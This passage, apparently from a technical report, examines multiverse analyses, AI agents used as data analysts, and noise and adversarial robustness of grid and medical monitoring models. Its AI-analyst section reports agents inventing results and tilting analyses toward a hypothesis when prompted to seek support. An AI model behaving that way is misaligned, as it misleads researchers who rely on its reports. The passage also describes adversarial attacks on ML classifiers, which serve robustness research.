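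All six matching versions also used 45-day periods, although the original study used 30-day periods. The re-run therefore does not seem to have reproduced the original result at the original period length, so "six of 3,072" is a poor measure of how fragile that result was. Anyone who runs a multiverse analysis on a published study should first check that the original settings reproduce the original result.

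Changing only the period length altered the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases, whereas changing only the rounding did so in about 2%, so a careful team should have spent its time on choosing the period length. Cassee and Feldt looked at 14 software studies that used the same statistical method, and none of them gave a reason for its period length.

### AI agents as the analysts

In 2026 researchers began to replace the teams of human analysts with AI agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each agent one of three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, or a US election survey. They also gave each agent a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree about what to estimate. The agents still had to choose how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model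 to use.

Bertran and colleagues used four language models and five personas. One persona was neutral. In the others, they described the hypothesis as plausible, described it as implausible (the sceptical persona), told the agent to look for analyses that supported it, or encouraged the agent to search for them much more aggressively. On the election survey, even the valid analyses gave both positive and negative estimates. The share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported was higher with the most aggressive persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 points on the programming trial. Calling a hypothesis plausible made much less difference than asking for evidence in its favour.

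Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, then reviewed each run for invented results, the wrong target quantity and other serious faults. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed (67%), although Balaji and colleagues give a pass rate of 86% for the same study. Claude rejected 23% of runs with the neutral persona and 57% with the most aggressive one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them, so a reader can't use a validity check to find out whether someone ran 50 valid analyses and kept the best one. Claude's own runs had the lowest rejection rate, 18%, against 48% for Qwen3 Coder, which may be because it was the best analyst or because it missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

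Gao and Xiao repeated Menkveld's design with 150 agents, using trading data for a large US share fund from 2015 to 2024. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. Both can be right, because the value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates.

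The agents' choice of measure depended heavily on which model they ran. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose autocorrelation, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 chose variance ratios. Gao and Xiao also tried 35 agents running OpenAI models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. A team that used only those models would have seen little disagreement about volume and might have thought the answer was reliable.

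More discussion did not help the agents find a best method. Written reviews from other agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents five top-rated reports sharply reduced the spread among those that settled on the same measure, but much of that reduction came from copying. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

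The agents also explored fewer options than the human teams did. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the approach based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao think the wording of the instructions they gave the agents may explain part of this. Until someone separates the effect of the wording from the agents' own tendencies, agreement among AI analysts is weak evidence that human experts would agree.

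Gao and Xiao had agents list the possible choices in ten published papers, mostly on information systems. A separate agent rated each option before anyone had run it. After reproducing the original estimates, the agents ran 1,755 versions. Depending on the paper and the outcome, 0% to 78% of versions kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result, and 22% to 100% kept at least the direction. The ten papers are not a random sample, so these figures can't be used to estimate how reliable the journal is. The work took a median of $56 in model fees per paper and a few hours of computing, and these figures are easier to generalise from.

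When analyses take little effort to run, it is easier to check a result, but also easier to pick a favourable one or stop at the first answer. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated analyses to 48 people. Those who saw a single extreme result put too much weight on it and rarely suggested specific alternatives. Seeing several analyses reduced this, but nine helped little more than three.

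### Auspurg's objection to large multiverses

The sociologist Katrin Auspurg argues that poor analyses outnumber and obscure the sound ones in large multiverses. Suppose, for example, that a study has six decisions with three options each, and one option for each decision is poor. Only 64 of the 729 versions avoid every poor option. If all 64 favour method A and the other 665 divide evenly between A and its rival, A wins in about 54% of all versions, which looks like a near tie even though the sound analyses are unanimous.

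In 2021, Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad also warned that authors seldom explain why their alternative analyses are reasonable, and that a multiverse built without that justification can become a "black hole".

Analysts can remove poor options before running anything. Gao and Xiao's reviewing agent rejected 281 of 1,857 options, but it rated another 624 "questionable", and someone still has to decide what to do with those. In three of the ten papers, it rejected the authors' own main choice, which they would presumably defend. Screening helps, but part of the disagreement then becomes about who should do it. Tom Heyman and colleagues (2025) suggest asking several independent raters which options are equivalent, which at least makes the judgement less dependent on one person.

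Linde and colleagues prefer a small set of important versions that the researchers register in advance. This answers much of Auspurg's objection, though they admit that choosing the set gives researchers another degree of freedom. A small set can also leave out the decision that matters. For example, the utility's engineers would not have noticed their problem if they had included only random splits.

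Another reply is to report results separately for each option, so that readers can ignore the ones they reject. Linde and colleagues re-ran a study claiming that children who are similarly kind and helpful are more likely to be friends. Only 47 of 324 versions of the analysis clearly supported the claim. Half of the versions measured similarity by squared differences, which the original study had not used, and only six of those 162 clearly supported the claim. Of the 162 that used the original measure, only 41 did. The evidence for the claim is therefore weak even for readers who reject squared differences.

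Auspurg's objection is therefore much stronger against a single percentage for the whole multiverse than against a table that shows the effect of each option.

### Counting versions and assigning probabilities

A share of versions is not a probability, even after every poor option is removed. Gao and Xiao make this point about their own figures, which count near-duplicates separately and leave out any version that no agent proposed.

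The friendship study, for example, contains many near-duplicates. Its 324 versions include six ways of fitting the statistical model and three random seeds, which are arbitrary starting numbers for the computer's calculations, so each combination of the other choices appears 18 times. Linde and colleagues effectively ran 18 analyses 18 times each.

The same problem could change the headline result in the invented case. Suppose the engineers add a second time-blocked split, which tests on later months instead of later weeks, and the winners are the same as under the first. A now wins 18 of 36 versions, or 50%. With a third time-blocked split that gives the same winners, A wins 21 of 48, or 44%. Its share has fallen from 62% because the engineers added more time-blocked splits, even though neither method performs any differently.

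Counting every version equally treats them all as equally relevant. DECIDE allows analysts to give some options more weight. If the engineers put 90% of the weight on the time-blocked split because they care mostly about the control room, A's share in the original 24 versions becomes 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 33%. The engineers have to base the 90% on what they know about how the utility will use the software, because counting versions can't supply it. The 33% is also not the probability that A will do better next month. All 24 versions use the same archive, so they could all be wrong if it covers an unusually mild year.

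## Why small input noise can cost much accuracy, and how to test for it

None of the utility's 24 versions changed the meter readings that the models received. When readings contain errors, the accuracy a model loses depends on how far each case lies from the model's *decision boundary* (the set of points where its answer changes) and on the direction of the errors.

### The margin of a linear model

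The simplest case is a linear model with two possible answers. It multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and answers "overload" if the total $w\cdot x+b$ is above zero and "safe" if it is below. An error $\delta$ in the inputs changes the total by $w\cdot\delta$. Among errors of the same length, the one that points along the weights changes the total most, by $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The total has to move by $|w\cdot x+b|$ to reach zero, so the shortest error that takes the input to the boundary has length

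$$r=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}$$

This is the margin, and worst-case noise only has to be slightly longer than $r$ to change the answer.

Now suppose that each input has its own independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The change in the total is then also normally distributed, with standard deviation $s\|w\|$. The answer changes if the total moves by more than $|w\cdot x+b|$ in the wrong direction, which happens with probability

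$$P(\text{answer changes})=\Phi(-r/s)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The number of inputs does not appear in this formula, but it does affect the length of the noise. The squared errors add up to about $ds^2$, so the typical length is $s\sqrt d$.

When an input with $d=1{,}000$ dimensions lies at distance $r=1$ from a linear decision boundary, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s=0.5$ in each dimension has a length of about 16. It changes the answer in only 2.3% of cases, because nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. A worst-case error points directly at the boundary, so it can change the answer with a length of 1.

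This protection depends heavily on the errors being independent. If their covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, the standard deviation of the change in the total is $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. If the 1,000 weights are equal and each pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the answer changes in 27% of cases instead of 2.3%, although each meter is as accurate as before. If all the inputs share one error, the answer changes in 47% of cases. Meters that share a clock or a calibration procedure could well have correlated errors. But a shared error cancels out if the weights add up to zero, as they do in a model that only compares meters with one another.

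*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives the general relation between the margin and correlated noise. It also covers rounding errors, which have a maximum size for each input. If a linear model relies on only one of 1,000 inputs, the other 999 don't make it more robust to random rounding errors, because a random error in that one input needs to be only about as large as a worst-case error to change the prediction.

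### Margins in trained networks

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the linear formula need not apply to them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar relation holds if the boundary curves little enough near the input. They studied partly random noise, in which the change is the most harmful one that uses only $m$ randomly chosen directions. Their theory predicts that this change must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the margin to cross the boundary.

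Fawzi and colleagues checked the prediction on image classifiers from two families, LeNet and VGG. The average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one, even when $m$ was only 1% of $d$. For a VGG network, the theory gives a factor of about 400 with a single random direction, which is why such networks tolerate so much random noise, but only 10 with 1% of the directions. In one demonstration, they changed a network's answer by adding copies of three words, too faint for a person to see, to a picture.

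The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the margin from the error rate under noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model that is wrong 1% of the time when $s=0.1$, so its nearest error must be 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs each, noise of that size has a typical length of 5.5, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. A model can therefore be 99% accurate under random noise and still be fooled by a much smaller change that an attacker chooses.

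Ford and colleagues then tested several networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. For most images, the nearest error they found was about as far away as the linear formula predicted. The formula is much less accurate for a single image. For one picture of a panda, it predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest error of a particular kind, but a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024.

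They also applied a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of noisy inputs, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy inputs lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem doesn't cover clean inputs. One network for reading handwritten digits was an exception to the general pattern, because training had made it more robust to small worst-case changes but no better under random noise.

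More recent measurements suggest that the nearest error is rarely an isolated point. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the decision boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions from each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was close in all of these directions, and usually in the directions between them too. *Adversarial training*, in which a network learns from worst-case versions of its training inputs, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The boundary depended much more on the training method than on the network's design or test accuracy.

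### A test set with many cases near the boundary

Accuracy under noise depends on the margins of all the test cases, meaning their distances from the model's decision boundary. As an invented example, suppose a utility's model predicts overloads perfectly on clean data, and each case lies either 0.5 or 3 noise standard deviations from the boundary. Noise changes the prediction in 30.9% of the near cases, since $\Phi(-0.5)=0.309$, but in 0.1% of the far ones.

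The utility could test the model on every hour of the year, in which case 30% of the cases are near. It could also test only the hours when the line was busy enough for an engineer to consult the model, in which case 90% are near. Accuracy under noise is then

$$1-(0.3\times0.309+0.7\times0.001)\approx 91\%$$

on the first test set, and

$$1-(0.9\times0.309+0.1\times0.001)\approx 72\%$$

on the second. Both test sets are defensible. The first suits software that acts automatically every hour, and the second suits a tool that engineers turn to when they are in doubt. If the control room requires 85% accuracy, the model passes on one and fails on the other, which makes this a reversal. The clean tests give no warning because the model scores 100% on both. Accuracy falls below 85% once about 48% of the cases are near.

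Some of the lost accuracy may come from the meter rather than the model. If a line is carrying 798 MVA against a limit of 800, any method that relies on the same imperfect meter will often be wrong, and only a better reading can help. Anyone investigating a drop in accuracy should check how much spare capacity the line had in the cases where the prediction changed, since only changes far from the limit suggest a badly fitted model. They should also check how errors are scored, since confusing 799 with 801 counts as a full mistake but may do little harm in practice.

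### Features built from differences

Many models use the change between two readings as an input, because a rising flow or a falling frequency can give early warning of trouble. But subtraction removes most of the signal and leaves the noise. Suppose that two readings of a grid's frequency, near 50 hertz, each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 hertz, and that the true change between them is 0.005. The error in the difference is

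$$\sqrt{0.01^2+0.01^2}\approx0.014$$

The signal is therefore about a third of the noise. Each reading is accurate to 0.02%, yet the difference has the wrong sign 36% of the time.

Taking readings more often makes the sign of the measured change less reliable, because the true change between readings shrinks but the measurement error doesn't. Waiting longer between the two readings helps, but delays the warning. If the frequency keeps changing at the same rate for ten intervals, the change grows to 0.05 and the sign is wrong only about once in 5,000 times. Errors that the two readings share also cancel out. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error in the difference falls to 0.0045, slightly less than the signal. So before dropping such a feature, a developer should find out whether the meter's error drifts slowly or changes with every reading.

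### Noisy training inputs

Noise in the training inputs does a different kind of damage, because it makes a model underestimate the effect of those inputs. In an ordinary straight-line fit, the slope shrinks by the *attenuation factor*:

$$\text{fitted slope}=\text{true slope}\times\frac{\operatorname{var}(x)}{\operatorname{var}(x)+\operatorname{var}(\text{error})}$$

Errors in the input readings spread them out without equally spreading out the quantity being predicted, so the best-fitting line is flatter than it would be without the errors. More data averages out random errors in the recorded outputs but does not correct the flattening.

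For example, suppose demand rises by 20 MW for each degree of temperature. Suppose also that the true temperature has a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The factor is then 9/(9 + 2.25), or 0.8, so the fitted slope is 16 MW per degree. On a day that is really 6 degrees warmer than average, the model predicts 96 MW of extra demand instead of 120 MW.

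Neural networks can show the same bias. In *Error-in-variables modelling for operator learning*, Patel, Manickam and colleagues (2022) trained one on noisy data to reproduce part of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. On clean test inputs, the average size of the network's response was 2.40, compared with 7.75 for the true response. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent a network from memorising its training data, did not remove the bias.

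Whether a flatter slope is a fault depends on the inputs the model will receive in use. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors for the invented demand model, if temperature is the only thing that affects demand:

| Model | Exact temperatures in use | Noisy temperatures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact temperatures (20 MW per degree) | 0 MW | 30 MW |
| Trained on noisy temperatures (16 MW per degree) | 12 MW | 27 MW |

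The model with the "wrong" slope does better with noisy readings because it reacts less to their errors. A utility keeping its current thermometers should use that model, but one about to install much better thermometers should use the other. This is another reversal, and testing only on clean data would not reveal it.

### How to run a noise test

A noise test can follow five steps:

1. Estimate the size of each input's error, and the correlations between errors, from calibration logs and from meters that measure the same thing.
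2. Add errors of that kind to the raw readings, then recalculate every feature built from them.
3. Do this at several noise levels, such as half, one, two and four times the recorded size, with many random draws at each. Give every model the same draws.
4. Plot accuracy against noise for the model and for a simple baseline, such as assuming that the next hour will be like the last one.
5. Search for worst-case changes of similar sizes, and report what they do separately.

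The instrument records matter most. If two similar meters measure the same flow and their errors are independent, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times that of each meter's error. An error that both meters share cancels out of the difference, so finding it requires comparing at least one meter with a more accurate instrument.

Researchers without such records often scale the noise to the spread of each input. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) raised the noise from zero to one standard deviation of each numerical input in steps of 0.01. They left categories such as a patient's sex unchanged and rounded inputs that must be whole numbers. This is a convenient way to compare models, but an input can vary widely and still be measured very accurately. In one of their five data sets,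 on deaths from cancer, the only input was the calendar year, which people rarely record with random error.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In the frequency example, a developer who adds 1% noise to the difference of 0.005 will simulate an error of 0.00005, but the real error is 0.014. Storage can add errors too. Ford and colleagues tested an image classifier on photographs with heavy random noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise just before classification, but 10% accurate on a published set of noisy photographs that had then been compressed as JPEGs. The two sets look almost the same to a person. The test data should therefore go through the same storage and processing as the data in use.

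Repeated draws show how much luck affects the result. For each noise level, Levene and Harris report the error that 95% of draws stay below, which is more useful than an average to an operator who gets only one draw. But more draws will not make up for a small or unrepresentative set of test hours.

For the invented overload model, the noise curves look like this:

| Noise, relative to the recorded size | Accuracy, all hours | Accuracy, busy hours |
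|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 95% | 86% |
| Recorded size | 91% | 72% |
| Twice | 83% | 63% |
| Four times | 71% | 57% |

If a simple rule scored 80% on the busy hours and its score barely changed with noise, the model would beat it at half the recorded noise level but lose to it at the full level. A report that gave only accuracy without added noise would lead readers to choose the model for a control room with the full recorded noise, although the rule would be more accurate there.

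Looking at the whole curve is safer than relying on a single summary figure. Levene and Harris rank their five networks with an index that compares the shapes of the curves after removing their scale. The cancer-deaths network ranks as the most robust, yet the upper bound on its error doubles when the noise reaches only 5% of the input's spread, sooner than for any of the others. Doubling is not an ideal measure either, because it makes accurate models look fragile. Their heart-disease network never quite reaches double its clean error, partly because that error is already nearly eight times that of their digit-reading network. It is also hard to learn much from the cancer-deaths network, because they trained and tested it on the same 31 data points.

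In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) tested 15 algorithms with errors in the training data, the test data or both. They found that the same poor data affected different models differently. A team choosing between methods should therefore test each one in all three cases, since the demand example shows that the methods' ranking can change from one case to another.

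Worst-case results need their own column because they measure the effect of the most harmful change of a given size. The usual search starts from a real input and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that increases the model's error fastest, keeping the total change within a set limit. If the search finds no harmful change, one may still exist. Several published defences seemed to work only because they made errors harder for the search to find. Ford and colleagues tested a number of these and found that none improved accuracy under random noise. A defence that helps against worst-case changes but not random ones is therefore worth testing further, though the digit-reading network shows that such a defence may still work.

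### Training with noise

Adding noise to the training inputs is easy and often effective, but it mainly protects against the kind of noise that the developer adds. In Ford and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, this training raised a classifier's average accuracy under random noise from 40% to 68%, but accuracy fell from 60% to 54% in simulated fog and from 45% to 39% on low-contrast images. On the JPEG versions of the noisy pictures, the gain from training with noise was 4 points instead of 27.

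Training on noisy images doesn't completely remove the effect of noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way was 99.9% accurate on its noisy training images but only 77.5% accurate on new images with the same noise. By comparison, an ordinary network was 95% accurate on clean images.

The attenuation formula is another reason to measure the noise first. Adding noise to the training temperatures flattens the slope of the demand model. This helps only if the real readings are about as noisy. A team that adds far too much noise will get a model that barely responds to temperature.

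Adversarial training gives better protection against worst-case changes, but it can make a model worse at other things. On the most severe low-contrast version of CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for the ordinary one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise called *probabilistic robustness*, which trains a model to withstand most changes of a given size instead of all of them, and reports a milder trade-off with accuracy. This seems a sensible aim for a model whose inputs come from faulty meters, but an attacker would look for the remaining changes.

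### Filtering the inputs

A filter reduces noise before it reaches the model, most simply by averaging recent readings. Averaging four readings with independent errors halves the noise, which would raise the invented model's accuracy on busy hours from 72% to 86%, just above the required 85%. But the average lags behind sudden changes in flow. The first average after a jump reflects only a quarter of it, and with one reading a minute, the average takes another three minutes to catch up. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that stays the same from one reading to the next.

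Filtering the training data can reduce attenuation. Patel and colleagues fitted a filter and a network together, so that the network learned from smoothed inputs while the method estimated how noisy the originals were. This recovered the response in Burgers' equation much better than ordinary training did. The method assumes that the true signal is smooth and the noise is independent from point to point, so it could erase a real spike. On another equation, which describes a system changing over time, it did about as well as ordinary training. Older corrections for straight-line fits, such as Deming regression, don't require a smooth signal, but Patel and colleagues point out that the analyst must already know the variance of the errors, so the instrument records are useful here too.

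### Certified bounds

A *certified bound* is a proof that a model's answer stays the same for every input within a given range. Random testing can't prove this, however many inputs it samples.

*Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (Su and Zhao, 2024) uses such proofs when choosing how much each power station should generate. A neural network estimates whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, which is much faster than a full simulation. A program called a verifier then checks whether the estimate stays on the safe side for every combination of demand and renewable output within the forecast error. If the estimate doesn't, the method adjusts the safety margin and recalculates the generation levels. Su and Zhao report only a slight increase in the cost of running a 500-bus test grid.

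Verifiers differ in how exact they are. A complete verifier finds the network's lowest possible output for inputs within the range, which can take a very long time for a large network. An incomplete one replaces the network's bends with straight lines and calculates a value that the output can't fall below. The proof succeeds if that value is safe. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the true minimum might still be safe. An operator who treats every "unknown" as unsafe will sometimes pay for precautions the grid didn't need.

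A certificate is also much more demanding than a test with random noise. If each input to the linear model with 1,000 equal weights can be wrong by up to 0.5, all the errors could push the same way, so a certificate requires a margin of about 16. A case with a margin of 3 would fail certification, even though independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 would change the answer only about once in a billion times. For ordinary meter errors, that is probably more caution than most decisions need. Certification makes more sense where the errors may be strongly correlated or where someone could tamper with the readings.

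Even then, the proof doesn't show that the model's answer is correct. If Su and Zhao's network wrongly estimates that the grid would stay stable, a certificate guarantees only that the network will give the same wrong answer throughout the range.

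## What noise tests have found in power grids and other operated systems

An early test of grid models, *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, looked only at worst-case changes to the inputs. In 2018 the researchers attacked two models without access to their internals. They trained their own copy of each model on the same data, found input changes that worsened the copy's results, and used those changes on the original.

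The first model, a three-layer neural network, sorted voltage signals into four classes: normal, sag, impulse and distortion. The researchers constructed 800 signals and kept 200 for testing. The model classified 97.5% of the test signals correctly, and 67.5% after an attack changed 40% of the points in each signal at a noise level of 0.1. The paper's introduction mentions an attack that fooled the classifier on over 70% of signals but gives no setting for that figure, so the 67.5% accuracy is safer to quote. The noise level is an attack setting, not a size in volts, so it is hard to compare with the accuracy of a real meter.

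The second model forecast the electricity use of a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle. It was a *recurrent network*, which reads a series of inputs in order and carries a memory from one to the next. Here the researchers did report how far the inputs moved when the attack changed a tenth of them:

| Noise level | Change in temperature inputs | Change in occupancy inputs | Forecast error |
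|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.35% | 2.4% | 25.9% |
| 0.03 | 1.1% | 6.9% | 31.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.9% | 12.4% | 55.4% |

The weakest attack multiplied the forecast error by five. An occupancy count could easily be 2.4% out on an ordinary day, but ordinary errors don't all push the forecast the wrong way. The researchers didn't test random errors of the same size, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase came from the size of the changes and how much from their direction.

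*Robustness of Machine Learning for Power Systems* (Kozak, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, examined how random and adversarial noise affect models that classify faults on a simulated 9-bus grid. The work was aimed at the small grids on ships and submarines. Kozak tested three types of neural network, varied the number of nodes and layers, and checked whether adding noise to the training data helped. Operators need to compare the two kinds of noise to choose a remedy, which is better security if a model fails only under attack, or better meters or a different model if it fails under random noise.

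### Predicting voltages from phasor measurements

A *phasor measurement unit* (PMU) measures the size and phase angle of the voltage at one point on the grid many times a second, using a clock it shares with other units. *Network Interdependency-Informed Power System Dynamic Trajectory Prediction* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated PMU readings to predict how plants that connect to the grid through inverters, such as solar farms and batteries, behave after a fault. Manufacturers often keep the inverters' control software secret, so engineers can't simply simulate these plants.

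The model receives two seconds of readings and predicts the next 18 seconds. It gets no new readings during that time, so it uses its own predictions as input, and an early error can grow. Chung and colleagues use one recurrent network per plant and train the networks together, with a penalty when their predictions imply the wrong voltages elsewhere on the grid.

They tested this on a 179-bus model of the western North American grid with ten inverter plants, adding PMU errors of up to 1%. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors over 400 test cases, with voltage as a percentage of its nominal value and angle in thousandths of a radian:

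| Method | Voltage, clean | Voltage, noisy | Rise | Angle, clean | Angle, noisy | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues' method | 0.24 | 0.27 | 14% | 4.2 | 4.7 | 13% |
| Graph neural network | 0.79 | 1.21 | 54% | 13.8 | 28.6 | 107% |
| Earlier method using power-flow results | 0.99 | 1.77 | 78% | 17.1 | 41.2 | 141% |
| Plain recurrent network | 1.93 | 4.85 | 151% | 41.8 | 66.8 | 60% |

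The voltage result looks solid, at least within the simulation. I would not rely on the angle result, because...

 the paper gives two different figures for it. In a second test, apparently on the same grid with the same 1% noise, the method's voltage error is again 0.27% but its angle error is 20.9 instead of 4.7. If 20.9 is right, noise made the angle error five times as large, a bigger rise than for any rival, although the method would still be the most accurate of the four.

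In the second test, Chung and colleagues also removed parts of the method. Without any information about the rest of the grid, its voltage error under noise was 0.97%. They credit the grid information with making the method robust. But they don't report errors on noise-free readings for the reduced versions, so the test shows only that this information improves accuracy on noisy readings, not that it makes the method less sensitive to noise.

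They also chose the competing methods, one of which is an earlier method by a co-author, designed for conventional generators and adapted for this comparison. They describe searching for the best penalty weight in their own method but describe no similar tuning for the others. A competing method's own developers might have got better results from it.

### State estimation with bad readings

Control rooms don't have a meter on everything, and the meters they do have never agree perfectly. *State estimation* finds the voltage and phase angle at every bus that best fit all the readings together. Software can then calculate the flow on every line, including lines without a meter. The classical method, *weighted least squares*, picks the state $x$ that minimises

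$$\sum_i\frac{(z_i-h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the reading of meter $i$, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter would show if the grid were in state $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its error. Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ gives accurate meters more weight. If two meters on one line read 790 and 802 MVA, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 MVA, the best estimate is 792.4 MVA, much closer to the more accurate meter's reading. The software usually also drops readings that fit badly and solves again.

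This works well if there are enough readings in the right places and the grid model is correct, since $h_i$ depends on the electrical properties of the lines. *GENCO* includes a learned estimator meant for cases where one of these conditions fails, and trains it on about 250,000 simulated cases for each of four grids. The paper adds random errors of 1% to voltages and 2% to power readings, removes some readings, and shifts others by three standard deviations to create outliers.

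The learned estimator beat weighted least squares on grids of 14 and 30 buses, with voltage errors up to ten times smaller. Weighted least squares was more accurate on the larger grids, of up to 118 buses. The gap narrowed as readings became scarcer and outliers more common.

The network always returns an estimate, even when weighted least squares fails to reach a solution. In those cases, the network's error was on average only about 11% higher than in the others, which makes it a plausible backup. The operator would still want to know about the failure, because it is a sign of trouble with the readings or the grid model.

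The learned estimator also handled wrong line properties better. A line's resistance changes with its temperature, but the values on file may stay the same. When the developers altered the lines and gave both estimators the old values, the learned estimator's advantage grew. The classical method enforced equations that no longer held, so its outlier check rejected good readings and it failed more often.

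Some test conditions favoured one method over the other. Weighted least squares received the exact size of the meter errors, which the network had to infer, but the network had trained on the same kinds of error that appeared in the test. An outlier of three standard deviations is only a 3% error in a voltage, which is hard to tell from ordinary noise. A dead meter that reads zero would be much easier for weighted least squares to reject, and the network had never trained on one.

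The "sparse" tests used at least five readings per bus, which is more than the common rule of thumb of four and the 3.2 to 4.6 used by the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec. The developers needed more because they placed the meters at random instead of where an engineer would put them. A utility with a grid of a thousand buses or more has no reason yet to replace its classical estimator.

### Noise and a changed grid

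An error in the recorded data doesn't change the grid itself, so the correct answer stays the same, whereas a line outage can change it. For example, if two parallel lines carry 300 MVA each and one trips, the other then carries about 600 MVA. A model that still predicts 300 MVA for that line is stable, but its prediction is only about half the actual load.

Ghamizi, Bojchevski and colleagues (2024), in *SafePowerGraph*, build this difference into their definition of robustness. They compare the model's answer $h$ with the answer $g$ of a conventional solver after the same change $\delta$, and require the two to stay within a tolerance $\mu$:

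$$\|h(x+\delta)-g(x+\delta)\|\le\mu$$

A tester therefore has to run the solver again for every outage, because comparing the model with the old answers would count correct predictions as errors. Outages are common. Ghamizi and colleagues cite a report of 1,972 major disturbances on the Nordic grids in 2022, associated with 1,345 faults on overhead lines. They conclude from more than 200 evaluations, covering outages and changes in load and price, that robustness depends heavily on the model's design and on whether it learns from the physical equations as well as from solved examples.

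Changed conditions can do more harm than noise. When Chung and colleagues widened the range of loads and tripped a generator that had never tripped in training, their method's voltage error doubled, whereas PMU noise raised it by 14%. Liu and colleagues' optimal power flow networks also failed under changed conditions, on the heavily loaded grid.

The size of the error depends on how far the grid differs from the training data. *GENCO*'s power-flow network, trained on a 118-bus grid, left an average of 0.27 MVA unaccounted for at each bus with every line in service, and 0.58 MVA with two elements out. On a 57-bus grid that it had never trained on, the figure was 49 MVA, about as much as the average power at a bus. A conventional solver had almost no error in any of these cases. A utility that adds a substation should therefore retest such a network, even if it passed every earlier noise test.

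### A safety monitor for insulin delivery

Medical device software must also give warnings based on imperfect readings. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and tells a pump how much insulin to deliver. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) tested neural networks that check each command and predict whether it will put the patient in danger. All the patients were simulated, using two simulators.

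In the first simulator, a recurrent network had an F1 of 0.93 on clean data, and a plain network had 0.89. Random noise in the sensor readings cut the recurrent network's F1 by 36.8% and the plain network's by 9.1%. If those percentages are measured from the clean scores, the F1 scores fell to about 0.59 and 0.81, so a developer who compared the networks only on clean data would pick the worse one for a noisy sensor.

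The paper doesn't specify the noise level at which these falls occurred. Zhou and colleagues used noise levels from 0.1 to 1 standard deviation of the sensor data, and the upper end is probably far larger than the error of a working glucose sensor.

In the second simulator, the plain network's F1 went up as the noise increased. Noisy readings set off more alarms, which caught hazards that the network had been missing. There were also more false alarms, so the patient's monitor would have been less precise despite its higher score.

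Worst-case input changes altered more of the networks' predictions than random noise did. In one example, a tiny change turned a 93% confident "unsafe" into a 99.98% confident "safe". The comparison isn't quite fair, because the worst-case changes could also affect the insulin commands, which the random noise left alone. When the attacker had only a substitute model, at most 23% of the recurrent network's predictions changed, about half as many as with full access.

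Zhou and colleagues then added medical safety rules to the training, such as stopping insulin when blood sugar is below 70. On average, this reduced the number of changed predictions by up to 22% under random noise and 54% under attack. The recurrent network's F1 on clean data fell from 0.93 to 0.86 in one simulator and from 0.95 to 0.90 in the other, although they write that the rules did not sacrifice accuracy. The plain network's F1 improved in both simulators, so the rules look like a clear gain for that network.

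### A different image-resizing routine

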